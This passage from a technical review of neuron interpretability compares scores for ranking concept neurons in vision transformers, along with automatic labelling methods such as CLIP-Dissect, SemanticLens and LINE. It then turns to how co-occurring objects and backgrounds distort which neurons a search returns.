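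The AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test statistic, so it can be used to test whether a neuron's activations differ between the two sets by more than chance. For one neuron in the final features of ViT-B/16, Bykov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for a poor label and below 0.005 for the labels that INVERT chose. Such a p-value assumes that the neuron and label were fixed in advance, so it overstates the evidence for a neuron selected as the best of 36,864.

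Average precision is also based on order, but it concentrates on the top of the ranking. For each positive image, it takes all images with at least the same activation, computes the share of them that are positive, and then averages these shares:

$$\text{AP}_j = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \frac{|\{k \in \text{pos} : s_{kj} \ge s_{ij}\}|}{|\{k : s_{kj} \ge s_{ij}\}|}.$$

For A, every share is 1. For B, the image with an activation of 6 has a share of 1/1. The two images at 5 tie with one comparison image, so each has a share of 3/4. The image at 4 has a share of 4/8. The average is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

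Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used average precision to find what they call expert units in language models. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that use a word in a particular sense and 100 to 1,000 that don't. They used each unit's maximum activation over a sentence to detect the concept, and ranked all units by average precision. They examined 221,184 units in the language model RoBERTa-L. Most concepts had fewer than 50 units with an average precision of at least 0.95, and the median was 7. In GPT2-L, another language model, most of the experts were in the layers that widen each token's vector. This fits Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that hidden units in vision transformers are easier to interpret than queries, keys and values, but the widening layers in GPT2-L also include the one that computes queries,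 keys and values.

The method needs almost no changes for images, since patches take the place of words. *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) kept the same ranking and showed that setting a few of the top units to their average value on the positive sentences steers what a language model writes. As few as three units could be enough in a model with 345 million parameters. This supports using average precision to find units that affect the output, at least for language.

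Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold, as coverage and selectivity do, and uses the same two sets, $A$ for the images that activate the neuron and $C$ for those that show the concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}, \qquad \frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{selectivity}} - 1 .$$

IoU is therefore high only if both coverage and selectivity are high. If each neuron in the example counts as active on its four highest images, A is active on exactly the four positives and has an IoU of 1. B is active on three positives and one comparison image, so its IoU is 3/5. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of coverage and selectivity, always gives the same ranking as IoU. Network Dissection computes IoU over pixels, but here each image counts once.

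The example gives the following scores:

| Ranking score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mean | 0.85 | 5 |
| Mean difference | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Positive images on which it is the more active neuron | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Standardised difference | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| IoU, four highest images active | 1.0 | 0.6 |

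Neuron B ranks first on the scores that depend on scale, and neuron A ranks first on all the others. Neuron C has an AUC, average precision and IoU of 1, although its one extreme activation lowered its correlation.

### Sanity checks for the scores

A score can correct for scale and still be unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated 18 scores with two tests. Each test starts with a neuron's correct label and makes it worse, which should lower a reliable score. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

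They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001. They ran the checks on real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated ideal neurons that are active exactly when the concept is present. In the simulations, the concept was present in anywhere from 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both checks, on both real and simulated neurons.

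Their "recall" is called selectivity here, and their "precision" is called coverage. Their "inverse AUC" uses the concept as the ground truth and the neuron's activation as the score, so it is the same as the AUC defined above. Their "inverse AUPRC" is average precision.

| Score here | Their name | Missing labels: real, ideal | Extra labels: real, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Recall | 98.66%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
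| Coverage | Precision | 45.73%, 0% | 99.81%, 100% |
| Mean difference | MAD | 59.81%, 60% | 99.34%, 100% |
| AUC | Inverse AUC | 52.81%, 60% | 99.99%, 100% |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99.15%, 100% | 95.58%, 89.54% |
| IoU | IoU | 93.62%, 100% | 99.81%, 100% |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.41%, 100% | 99.92%, 100% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and the version of AUPRC that treats the neuron as the ground truth. With yes-or-no labels, this AUPRC is the product of coverage and selectivity, plus a term that is small when the neuron is rarely active, so it falls when either coverage or selectivity falls.

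The failures follow from the definitions. Selectivity is the labelled share of the images that activate the neuron, so adding labels can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Coverage is an average over the labelled images, and a random half of those has the same average as the whole set, apart from some noise, so coverage fell for about half of the real neurons.

The mean difference and the AUC have a similar problem when the concept is rare. Removing half the labels moves some strongly activating images into the comparison group, but they are too small a share of it to change the score much. For ideal neurons, both scores passed the missing labels test when the concept appeared in at least 1% of inputs and failed at 0.1% and 0.01%. Real neurons show the same effect. For the outputs of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, removing labels lowered the mean difference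 for 49.47% of neurons and the AUC for 21.35%. On a dataset of birds where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, it lowered both for more than 95% of neurons.

Average precision narrowly missed the threshold because of one unusual case. When a concept already appears in half of the inputs, doubling its labels gives almost every input the label, so any ranking has an average precision close to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues call average precision's result borderline.

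Passing the checks does not prove that a score works well, so they also compared the scores on neurons with known functions, mostly classifier outputs. In each of ten setups, they scored every neuron-label pair, ranked them all together and measured how consistently the correct pairs came above the incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Score here | Average over the setups | ViT-B/16, 1,000 class outputs | ViT-B/16, with 400 broader categories added |
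|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Coverage | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| AUC | 0.7569 | 0.9415 | 0.8120 |
| Mean difference | 0.6952 | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
| Average precision | 0.6904 | 0.9999 | 0.1131 |
| Selectivity | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |

Correlation had the highest average. Almost every score worked when all the labels were single ImageNet classes, but differences appeared when the labels included broader categories such as "dog" alongside breeds such as "husky". Cosine similarity had the second-highest average, 0.8666, but it depends on a neuron's baseline activity. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons reduced the cosine similarity score from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other scores in the table stayed the same.

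### From comparing labels to comparing neurons

These tests mostly concern choosing between labels for one neuron, while a search for dog neurons compares many neurons for one label. Much of what the tests show about missing labels still applies. If each neuron is treated as either active or inactive, each score depends only on how many images fall into each of four groups: active with the concept, active without it, inactive with it and inactive without it. A neuron that is too broad for its concept produces the same counts as a label that is too narrow for its neuron. The mean difference and the AUC should therefore overrate broad neurons when the concept is rare, and selectivity should overrate neurons that respond to only part of the concept.

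Suppose 50 of 10,000 images show the concept. Neuron X has an activation of 1 on those 50 images and 0 on the rest. Neuron Y has an activation of 1 on the same 50 and on 50 unrelated images.

| Score | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.995 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the images that activate Y have nothing to do with the concept, but its AUC is almost perfect because the other 9,900 comparison images are all ranked correctly. In a list of real neurons, one with an AUC of 0.997 could easily rank first or fiftieth. Bykov and colleagues noticed a related pattern when labelling neurons, where the labels with the highest AUC tended to be single classes with few images, so they set a minimum frequency for labels. For one neuron in the convolutional network ResNet18,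 raising that minimum changed the label from a few kinds of large vehicle (AUC 0.96) to a much broader category (AUC 0.82).

Average precision did poorly on neurons with known functions, but this probably matters less in a search for one concept. A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of positives, so common labels have an advantage over rare ones. A husky neuron can also have a high average precision for "animal" if it ranks other animals above cars and furniture. Both effects distort comparisons between labels of different frequencies, but in a search for one concept, the frequency is the same for every neuron.

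The two sanity checks can't detect the problem of scale. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its mean difference by ten for every label, so its best label stays the same. But the same change can reverse the ranking of two neurons, as with A and B. The test on known functions does compare scores across neurons, but it uses a classifier's outputs, which are probabilities between 0 and 1 and so already share a scale. Hidden units don't share a scale, so the mean difference could perform worse on them than it does in the table.

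The sanity checks are also limited because their hidden units came from two convolutional networks, not vision transformers. For those units, Oikarinen and colleagues defined the correct label as the one with the highest IoU, which gives IoU an advantage. They warn that classifier outputs may differ systematically from hidden units. The mathematical reasons for the failures apply to any kind of neuron, but the exact order of the scores may differ from one kind to another.

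For a single concept, average precision is a good main score because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations and drops sharply when images without the concept rank near the top. Correlation is a useful second score. If a neuron ranks much higher on average precision than on correlation, its activations on the positives probably vary widely, as C's do.

### Set sizes and cut-offs

Average precision depends on the balance of the two sets, which the researcher chooses. If 40% of the collected images show dogs but only 1% of the images of interest do, the score makes every imperfect neuron look more selective than it would be in use. Weighting corrects this. Each positive image counts once, and each comparison image counts

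$$w = \frac{n_+}{n_-}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

times, where $\pi$ is the concept's real frequency. With four positives, six comparison images and $\pi = 0.01$, each comparison image counts 66 times. Neuron B's average precision then falls from 0.75 to 0.28, while A's stays at 1. The AUC does not change for either neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly recommend a sampling correction when a researcher deliberately oversamples the images that activate a neuron most. Without one, correlation failed their extra labels test.

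However, weighting cannot make up for images missing from the comparison set. Suppose a researcher tests neuron Y on its 50 positives and only 50 random comparison images. There is about a 78% chance that the sample contains none of the 50 unrelated images that activate Y, and Y then gets a perfect result on every score. Detecting rare false activations requires a comparison set much larger than the positive set.

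Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, measured how much the list of neurons depends on the choice of examples. They applied the expert method to language models and repeated each search eight times with different random sentences, using 100 to 500 positive sentences and either 1,000 or 2,000 comparison sentences. The overlap between two lists, measured as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either, was about 0.8. Using more positive sentences increased the overlap, but only slightly beyond 300. They settled on 400 positive and 1,000 comparison sentences. Images may need different numbers, but it is easy to run the same test on any collection by repeating the search on random subsets. A stable list can still be wrong, for example if another object accompanies the concept in every subset.

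When Fedzechkina and colleagues required a high average precision, the larger comparison set reduced the overlap. They suggest that the larger set contained more sentences related to the concept, or that it activated more polysemantic neurons. Part of the reduction may be arithmetic, because doubling the comparison set lowers the average precision of any imperfect neuron. Fewer neurons then exceed a fixed cut-off, so small changes affect the overlap more.

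A universal cut-off is hard to justify because the average precision of a random ranking depends on the share of positives. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as a positive association with the concept and scores below it as a negative one. But a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.29 with 400 positives and 1,000 comparison sentences, and 0.5 with equal sets. It is therefore safer to compare a neuron's average precision with the share of positives in the same search. Keeping a fixed number of neurons, such as the top 50, removes the need for a cut-off but always returns 50 neurons, even if none respond to the concept.

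Coverage and selectivity help interpret the remaining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues read high coverage with low selectivity as a sign that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to something more general than the concept. High selectivity with low coverage suggests that it responds to something more specific, such as one breed of dog. The top of a list for "dog" may therefore contain several neurons that each respond to only some dogs, and none that responds to all of them. A single ranking score would not distinguish this list from one whose neurons each respond to most dogs and some cats.

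## Finding a concept's neurons through automatic labels

Direct ranking needs a new set of sorted images for every concept. To find the neurons that respond to rain, for example, a researcher has to collect pictures with and without rain. With automatic labelling, a program first gives every neuron in the network a short description, and the researcher then looks up the neurons described as "dog" or "rain".

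The first labelling methods still depended on annotation. Network Dissection uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel, so it can only find concepts that Broden includes. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed this requirement by using CLIP to match images with words. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors of equal length. Training moves a picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the inner product of a picture's vector and a word's vector measures how well the word fits the picture. CLIP still learned from captions that people wrote, but nobody has to annotate the images used in the search.

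### How CLIP-Dissect works

CLIP-Dissect takes the network to study, a set of $N$ unlabelled probing images and a list of $M$ words. The images and the words can come from unrelated sources. It then works in three steps:

1. CLIP encodes each image $x_i$ as a vector $I_i$ and each word $t_m$ as a vector $T_m$. Their inner products $P_{im} = I_i \cdot T_m$ form the concept-activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per word.
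2. The network processes the same images, and the program records each neuron's activation on each image, by default the mean over positions.
3. For each neuron, the program compares the recorded activations with every column of $P$ and keeps the word that matches best.

The result depends heavily on how the third step measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the 1,000 outputs of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, where the correct label is the name of the class. Cosine similarity gave the correct name for only 15.9% of the outputs, compared with 95.0% for soft weighted pointwise mutual information (soft WPMI), the measure they adopted. They suspect cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

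Soft WPMI first turns each row of $P$ into probabilities over the words:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_{n} e^{aP_{in}}}, \qquad a = 10.$$

It then calculates how well word $m$ fits the images that activate neuron $k$ most, and compares this with the average for all neurons $C$ in the same layer:

$$E_k(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1 + q_{ik}\big(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big], \qquad \text{score}(m,k) = \log E_k(m) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} E_j(m)\Big).$$

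$q_{ik}$ is the assumed probability that image $i$ is an example of what neuron $k$ responds to. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all others. An image with $q_{ik} = 0$ contributes a factor of 1, so only these 100 images affect $E_k(m)$.

The method is "soft" because $q_{ik}$ stays below 1. If it were exactly 1, $E_k(m)$ would be a plain product of probabilities, and one stray photograph that CLIP could not connect with the word would bring it close to zero. Strict intersection has the same problem, since a single odd image can make it drop a neuron. Keeping $q_{ik}$ below 1 makes each factor at least $1 - q_{ik}$, which is 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the 100th, and this limits how much a stray image can lower $E_k(m)$.

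The second term lowers the score of words that fit almost everything. Suppose $E_k$ is 0.40 for "animal" and 0.30 for "dog", and the layer averages are 0.10 and 0.03. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, "animal" scores $\log 4 = 1.39$ and "dog" scores $\log 10 = 2.30$. The neuron gets the label "dog", although "animal" fits its images better.

This term also makes a neuron's label depend on the other neurons in its layer. For example, in a layer of 768 neurons, $E$ for "dog" might be twice as high for dog neurons as for the rest. If the layer has only one dog neuron, that neuron scores 0.69 for "dog". If it has 100, each scores 0.57, and a more specific word, such as the name of a breed, is more likely to become the label.

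CLIP-Dissect can choose the right word for a neuron even when no probing image shows what the word describes. According to Oikarinen and Weng, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, contains no dogs or birds. Using CIFAR-100 as the probing set, CLIP-Dissect found the correct breed for 46 of ResNet-50's 118 dog outputs and the correct species for 22 of its 59 bird outputs. It identified two heron outputs from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. But well-matched images work much better. Over all 1,000 outputs, accuracy was 46.2% with CIFAR-100 and 95.0% with ImageNet's validation images.

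Every neuron gets a best word, including neurons that respond to nothing a person could name. Oikarinen and Weng therefore proposed a minimum score of 0.16, based on two people's ratings of labels for 500 neurons. Labels above this minimum had an average rating of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for those below it. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0.16 means that $E$ is only 1.17 times the layer's average.

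### Labels in four vision transformers

Oikarinen and Weng tried their method, CLIP-Dissect, only briefly on ViT-B/16. They noticed that the units with the clearest labels in one of the last layers tended to respond to places such as kitchens and highways, even though the model had learned from object labels. Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label the feed-forward outputs of four vision transformers, and kept only the labels that scored above the mean for their layer. Their probing set of 113,305 images combined the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with the 63,305 images of Broden.

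| Model | Training | Average threshold | Labelled units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Images with class labels | 0.17 | 317 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images without labels | 0.21 | 323 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.17 | 309 |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden parts of images | 0.17 | 331 |

The last column is a poor measure of how interpretable the models are. A threshold at the mean keeps roughly the same share of units whether the labels are good or bad, because doubling every score in a layer also doubles the threshold. Dorszewski and colleagues chose this threshold to make layers and models comparable, and they acknowledge that it hides differences between them. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had more labelled units than the others. The choice of threshold also affects which units a search finds. A unit labelled "dog" with a score of 0.19 passes the supervised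 ViT's average threshold but not DINOv2's.

Across all the models, only 1,450 of the 20,000 words in the vocabulary remained after thresholding. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted these words into categories using two chatbots and manual corrections. Through the layers, the labels shifted from colours to objects and living things, with textures and materials most common in the early and middle layers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had a similar progression, although its middle layers had more textures and fewer objects. This similarity was not guaranteed, because the design of a convolutional network forces it to work up from small regions to large ones, while that of a vision transformer does not.

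The training method also affected the labels. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers had an activity as their label, such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often describe what people are doing. In MAE, almost half of the labelled units in the middle layers had a texture or material as their label.

Each layer had a little over 300 labelled units. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, so each label applied to at least three units on average. Late layers had about twice as many labels, so each applied to fewer than two units on average. Some first-layer labels, such as "green", appeared 10 to 20 times, whereas labels in later layers usually appeared once or twice. Searching for a colour can return many units from one layer, while searching for an object may return one or none.

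Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower task, reduced the number of different labels in late layers. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to recognise 200 bird species and, separately, eight types of blood cell. After training on blood cells, more units had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, living things and activities. After training on birds, more units had labels for colours, but labels for living things increased only slightly, mostly because of CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues interpret the losses as the models forgetting concepts that the new task doesn't require. The vocabulary may explain part of the effect, since a list of common words has few terms for the parts of a bird or the structures of a cell, so units that had become more specialised could share a general label.

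### Searching by embedding

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, skips the step of choosing a word for each neuron. It collects the images that activate neuron $k$ most, crops them to the relevant region, encodes them with a CLIP-style model $F$ and averages the results:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of cropped images. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. To search, the researcher encodes a query as $\vartheta_{\text{query}}$ and looks for the neurons with the highest value of

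$$\cos(\vartheta_{\text{query}}, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\text{null}}, \vartheta_k).$$

The null vector encodes an empty text template, and subtracting the similarity to it lowers the rank of neurons whose images would match almost any text. The query can be a word, a phrase, a picture or a combination of these, so a researcher can search for something hard to name by supplying a photograph of it.

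Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated the search on a version of ResNet-50. A query for "person" returned one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, both of which a lookup for the exact label "person" would probably have missed. Other queries found neurons for watermarks and bioluminescence. The network also had more than a hundred neurons related to dogs.

They did not repeat these searches on a vision transformer, where there is reason to expect worse results. Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar each neuron's example images are to one another and found that vision transformers generally scored lower than ResNets. They attribute this to the absence of ReLU, since units that can take both negative and positive values can mix several signals. They therefore treated each unit in a vision transformer's final layer as two, one described by its highest activations and one by its lowest.

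An average also describes a polysemantic neuron poorly. If half of a neuron's examples have one vector and half have another at right angles, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. With four such groups, the similarity falls to 0.5, and a neuron that responds only to a single, roughly related concept could rank higher. Grouping the examples first and encoding each group separately would avoid this. Dreyer and colleagues do group the examples, but they use the groups to measure how polysemantic a neuron is.

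The value of cropping is disputed. Dreyer and colleagues crop images to remove background unrelated to the neuron. For vision transformers, they have to rely on the enlarged activation map, which helps little in the last layer because maps there are almost uniform. Zaigrajew and colleagues question whether cropping suits neuron analysis, because two other labelling methods that depend on crops scored poorly in comparisons. They think crops are often hard to interpret and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". They did not test SemanticLens, and a software bug affected one of the two methods on vision transformers, so the dispute remains unresolved for these models.

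### Labels from a language model

Zaigrajew and colleagues designed LINE to find labels outside a fixed vocabulary. For each neuron, LINE keeps a list of scored concepts, starting with the five ImageNet classes whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random classes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the list to propose a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one concept to summarise the three with the highest scores, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

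For one ResNet-50 neuron, the initial scoreboard included "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. On average across the six models tested, a quarter of the final labels came from the language model rather than the list of ImageNet classes.

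Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the labels on 100 neurons per model. The AUC below measures how well a neuron's activations separate generated pictures of a label from ordinary photographs. The correlation is between the neuron's activations on ordinary photographs and how well each photograph fits the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. INVERT is the method that picks labels by AUC on annotated images, and DINOv3 is a successor to DINOv2.

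| Method | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: correlation | DINOv3: AUC | DINOv3: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.74 | 0.007 | 0.76 | 0.009 |
| INVERT | 0.79 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 0.024 |
| LINE, initial scoreboard only | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.035 |
| LINE, complete | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.94 | 0.032 |

LINE's advantage in AUC is large, but most of it on ViT-B/16 appears before the language model has proposed anything. INVERT and LINE's initial scoreboard both choose from the names of ImageNet classes, but in different ways. LINE chooses by activation on generated pictures, which is close to what the AUC test measures, and LINE and the test use the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's AUC on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.94 to 0.92, still well above the other methods.

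On ordinary photographs, the language model's proposals slightly lowered the correlation for both vision transformers. All the correlations are close to zero, so even the best labels barely predict how active a neuron will be on a given photograph. SigLIP may partly explain this, because its scores also vary among photographs that do not show the concept. Still, a label can produce pictures that strongly activate a neuron but poorly predict the neuron's activity on ordinary photographs.

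LINE tends to focus on the concept with the highest score so far, so it can miss the other concepts of a polysemantic neuron. The full scoreboard is therefore more useful than the final label to someone searching for a concept, because it may show that "dog" had the second-highest score. LINE is also slow. It makes five pictures for each of eleven proposals, which adds up to 55 new pictures per neuron, or about two million for the 36,864 hidden units of ViT-B/16. Image generation accounts for 88% of its computing time.

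### What a lookup can miss

The simplest failure occurs when the right term is missing from CLIP-Dissect's word list, because the method can only return words on that list. A list of single words, for example, has no entry for "traffic light" or "golden retriever". A researcher can add a term by editing a text file, but has to know that it is missing. In Oikarinen and Weng's tests on ResNet-50's outputs, the labels came closer in meaning to the true class names as the list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 words, and were almost perfect when the list consisted of the class names.

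A longer list creates more ways to miss a neuron, because its label may be a synonym of the query or a narrower or broader word. CLIP-Dissect labeled one ResNet neuron "chevrolet", while Network Dissection labeled it "car". LINE labeled a DINOv3 neuron "hen", while other methods labeled it "chicken". An exact search for "dog" would miss a dog neuron labeled "puppy", "terrier", "pet" or "leash", so an empty result is weak evidence that the network has no such neuron. Matching labels to the query by meaning instead of spelling finds close synonyms but also returns labels for related things.

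CLIP's mistakes also affect the labels. In the first layer of a larger ResNet, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably responds to stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably responds to blue. Human annotators made the second mistake too. CLIP-Dissect failed to detect that another neuron responds to white backgrounds. It does not use the location of the activations, so it cannot identify which part of a picture matters. Oikarinen and Weng also warn that it may fail in specialised fields such as astronomy, where CLIP is weak. When the network under study is CLIP, as was one of the four models that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, the labeller and the network may fail on the same concepts.

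Finally, a label describes only a neuron's strongest activations. In the study of four transformers, each label was based on 100 of 113,305 images, or 0.09%. Oikarinen and Weng tested wider ranges of activation in two ResNets and found that labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% often showed different things, especially for high-level concepts. A label also reveals little about coverage, the share of a concept's images that activate the neuron. ImageNet has 5,900 validation images of dogs, 50 for each of its 118 dog classes. A neuron that is active on only 100 of them could be labelled "dog" with a coverage of 0.017. Some neurons don't fit any single word, which is why linear explanations describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts.

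### Labels or direct ranking

| | Direct ranking | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 1,000 per concept, sorted by hand | About 100,000, unsorted |
| Models to run | The network | The network and CLIP |
| Work for another concept | New images and a new run | A lookup |
| Result for a concept | Every neuron with a score | The neurons with that label |
| Images that affect the result | All of them | Each neuron's top 100 |

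Computing time is rarely an obstacle for CLIP-Dissect. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes on a single graphics processor, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Dorszewski and colleagues have also published their labels for the feed-forward outputs of four models, so a first lookup in those models doesn't require running the method. Anyone who wants labels for hidden units still has to run it.

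Direct ranking works better for a single concept when images of it are available, because it measures how each neuron behaves on images with and without the concept. Labels are more useful for exploring a network, searching for many concepts, and finding neurons for concepts that have no labelled images.

A researcher can also avoid some of the problems with labels by keeping all of CLIP-Dissect's scores instead of only the best word for each neuron. When the neurons are sorted by their score for "dog", one labelled "pet" can still appear near the top. Within a layer, the second term of soft WPMI is the same for every neuron once the word is fixed, so only the fit to each neuron's top images affects the order. Scores from different layers have different baselines, so each layer needs its own list. The researcher can then rank the top neurons from these lists directly, using a smaller set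 of images that a person has checked.

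## Objects and backgrounds that appear alongside the subject

Photographs of dogs often also show leashes, lawns, sofas and people. A neuron that responds to one of these can score well in a search for dog neurons. Collecting more photographs only sometimes helps.

Averaging over more images reduces the effect of distractors that appear at random, but not of those that tend to appear with the concept. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every image that contains a certain distractor and 0 on every other image. If the distractor appears in a share $q_+$ of the positive set and $q_-$ of the comparison set, the neuron's mean difference is $q_+ - q_-$. If the distractor is a red ball that appears in 10% of images, with or without dogs, the two sets differ only by chance. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.06 with 50 images in each set and 0.006 with 5,000, so with the larger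 sets the ball has almost no effect on the ranking. A leash that appears in 80% of dog images and 5% of comparison images gives a difference of about 0.75 however many images there are.

### A leash neuron that outranks a dog neuron

For a neuron that is either active or inactive, the AUC depends on two numbers. The hit rate $H$ is its coverage, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of comparison images on which it is active. A random positive image has the higher activation with probability $H(1-F)$, and the two images tie with probability $HF + (1-H)(1-F)$. Since ties count half,

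$$\text{AUC} = H(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[HF + (1-H)(1-F)\big] = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}.$$

A perfect leash neuron has $H = 0.8$ and $F = 0.05$. Compare it with a dog neuron that is active on 70% of dog images and 2% of others. With positive and comparison sets of equal size, the scores are:

| Ranking score | Leash neuron | Dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.71 |
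| Average precision | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average precision, weighted as if 1% of images showed dogs | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The leash neuron ranks first on the three unweighted scores, although it does not respond to dogs. Weighting reverses the order because false alarms matter more when the concept is rare. The reversal depends on how common leashes are in the comparison set. If they appeared in 1% of comparison images instead of 5%, the leash neuron's weighted average precision would be 0.36, and it would rank first again.

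If leashes are equally common in both sets, $H = F$ and the leash neuron's AUC falls to 0.5. The dog neuron's AUC stays at 0.84, as long as its activity doesn't depend on leashes.

A researcher looking for a dog neuron can often tell from a neuron's errors that it responds to leashes instead. The comparison images without dogs that activate it will all contain leashes, and the dog images that don't activate it will all show dogs without leashes. The images that activate it most are less informative, since nearly all of them may show both a dog and a leash.

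### How often the top neurons respond to something else

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied this problem in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. They call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". For each class, they averaged each last-layer neuron's activation over the images that the model assigned to that class, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight for the class, and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Five crowd workers then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the activation, and versions of the images altered to increase the activation.

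In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the study from 232 classes to all 1,000. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs (12.6%) to be spurious. At least one of the five neurons was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were in 15 classes. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibexes, marmots and skis but core for volcanoes and valleys. Whether a neuron is a good result therefore depends on the concept being searched for.

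The 12.6% is only a rough guide to what a search in a vision transformer would return, because the network was convolutional and the selection used each neuron's contribution to the prediction, without a comparison set. Random comparison images would lower the rank of a neuron that responds to common backgrounds but, as the leash example shows, they don't remove a distractor that mostly appears with the subject.

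### Backgrounds in vision transformers

Vision transformers also have neurons that respond to backgrounds, such as the grass-and-snow neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found. To measure how much a whole model can infer from backgrounds, they took ImageNet pictures with a bounding box around the labelled object and masked everything either inside or outside the box.

| Normalised top-5 accuracy | Full image | Foreground only | Background only |
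|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 95.64% | 31.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.00% | 89.69% | 18.69% |

ViT-B/16 recognised more images than ResNet-50 from the background alone, and it lost less accuracy without the background. Ghiasi and colleagues warn that the boxes separate object from background imperfectly. A rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet, which may help a model that is good at using backgrounds. This mainly affects the foreground column, since masking the whole box removes nearly all of the object. However, the shape of the masked area still indicates the object's size and proportions.

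Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features than convolutional networks do. They tested 42 models by adding noise to parts of the image. Core accuracy, $a_C$, is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy, $a_S$, is the accuracy with noise inside it. They combined the two as relative core sensitivity:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}.$$

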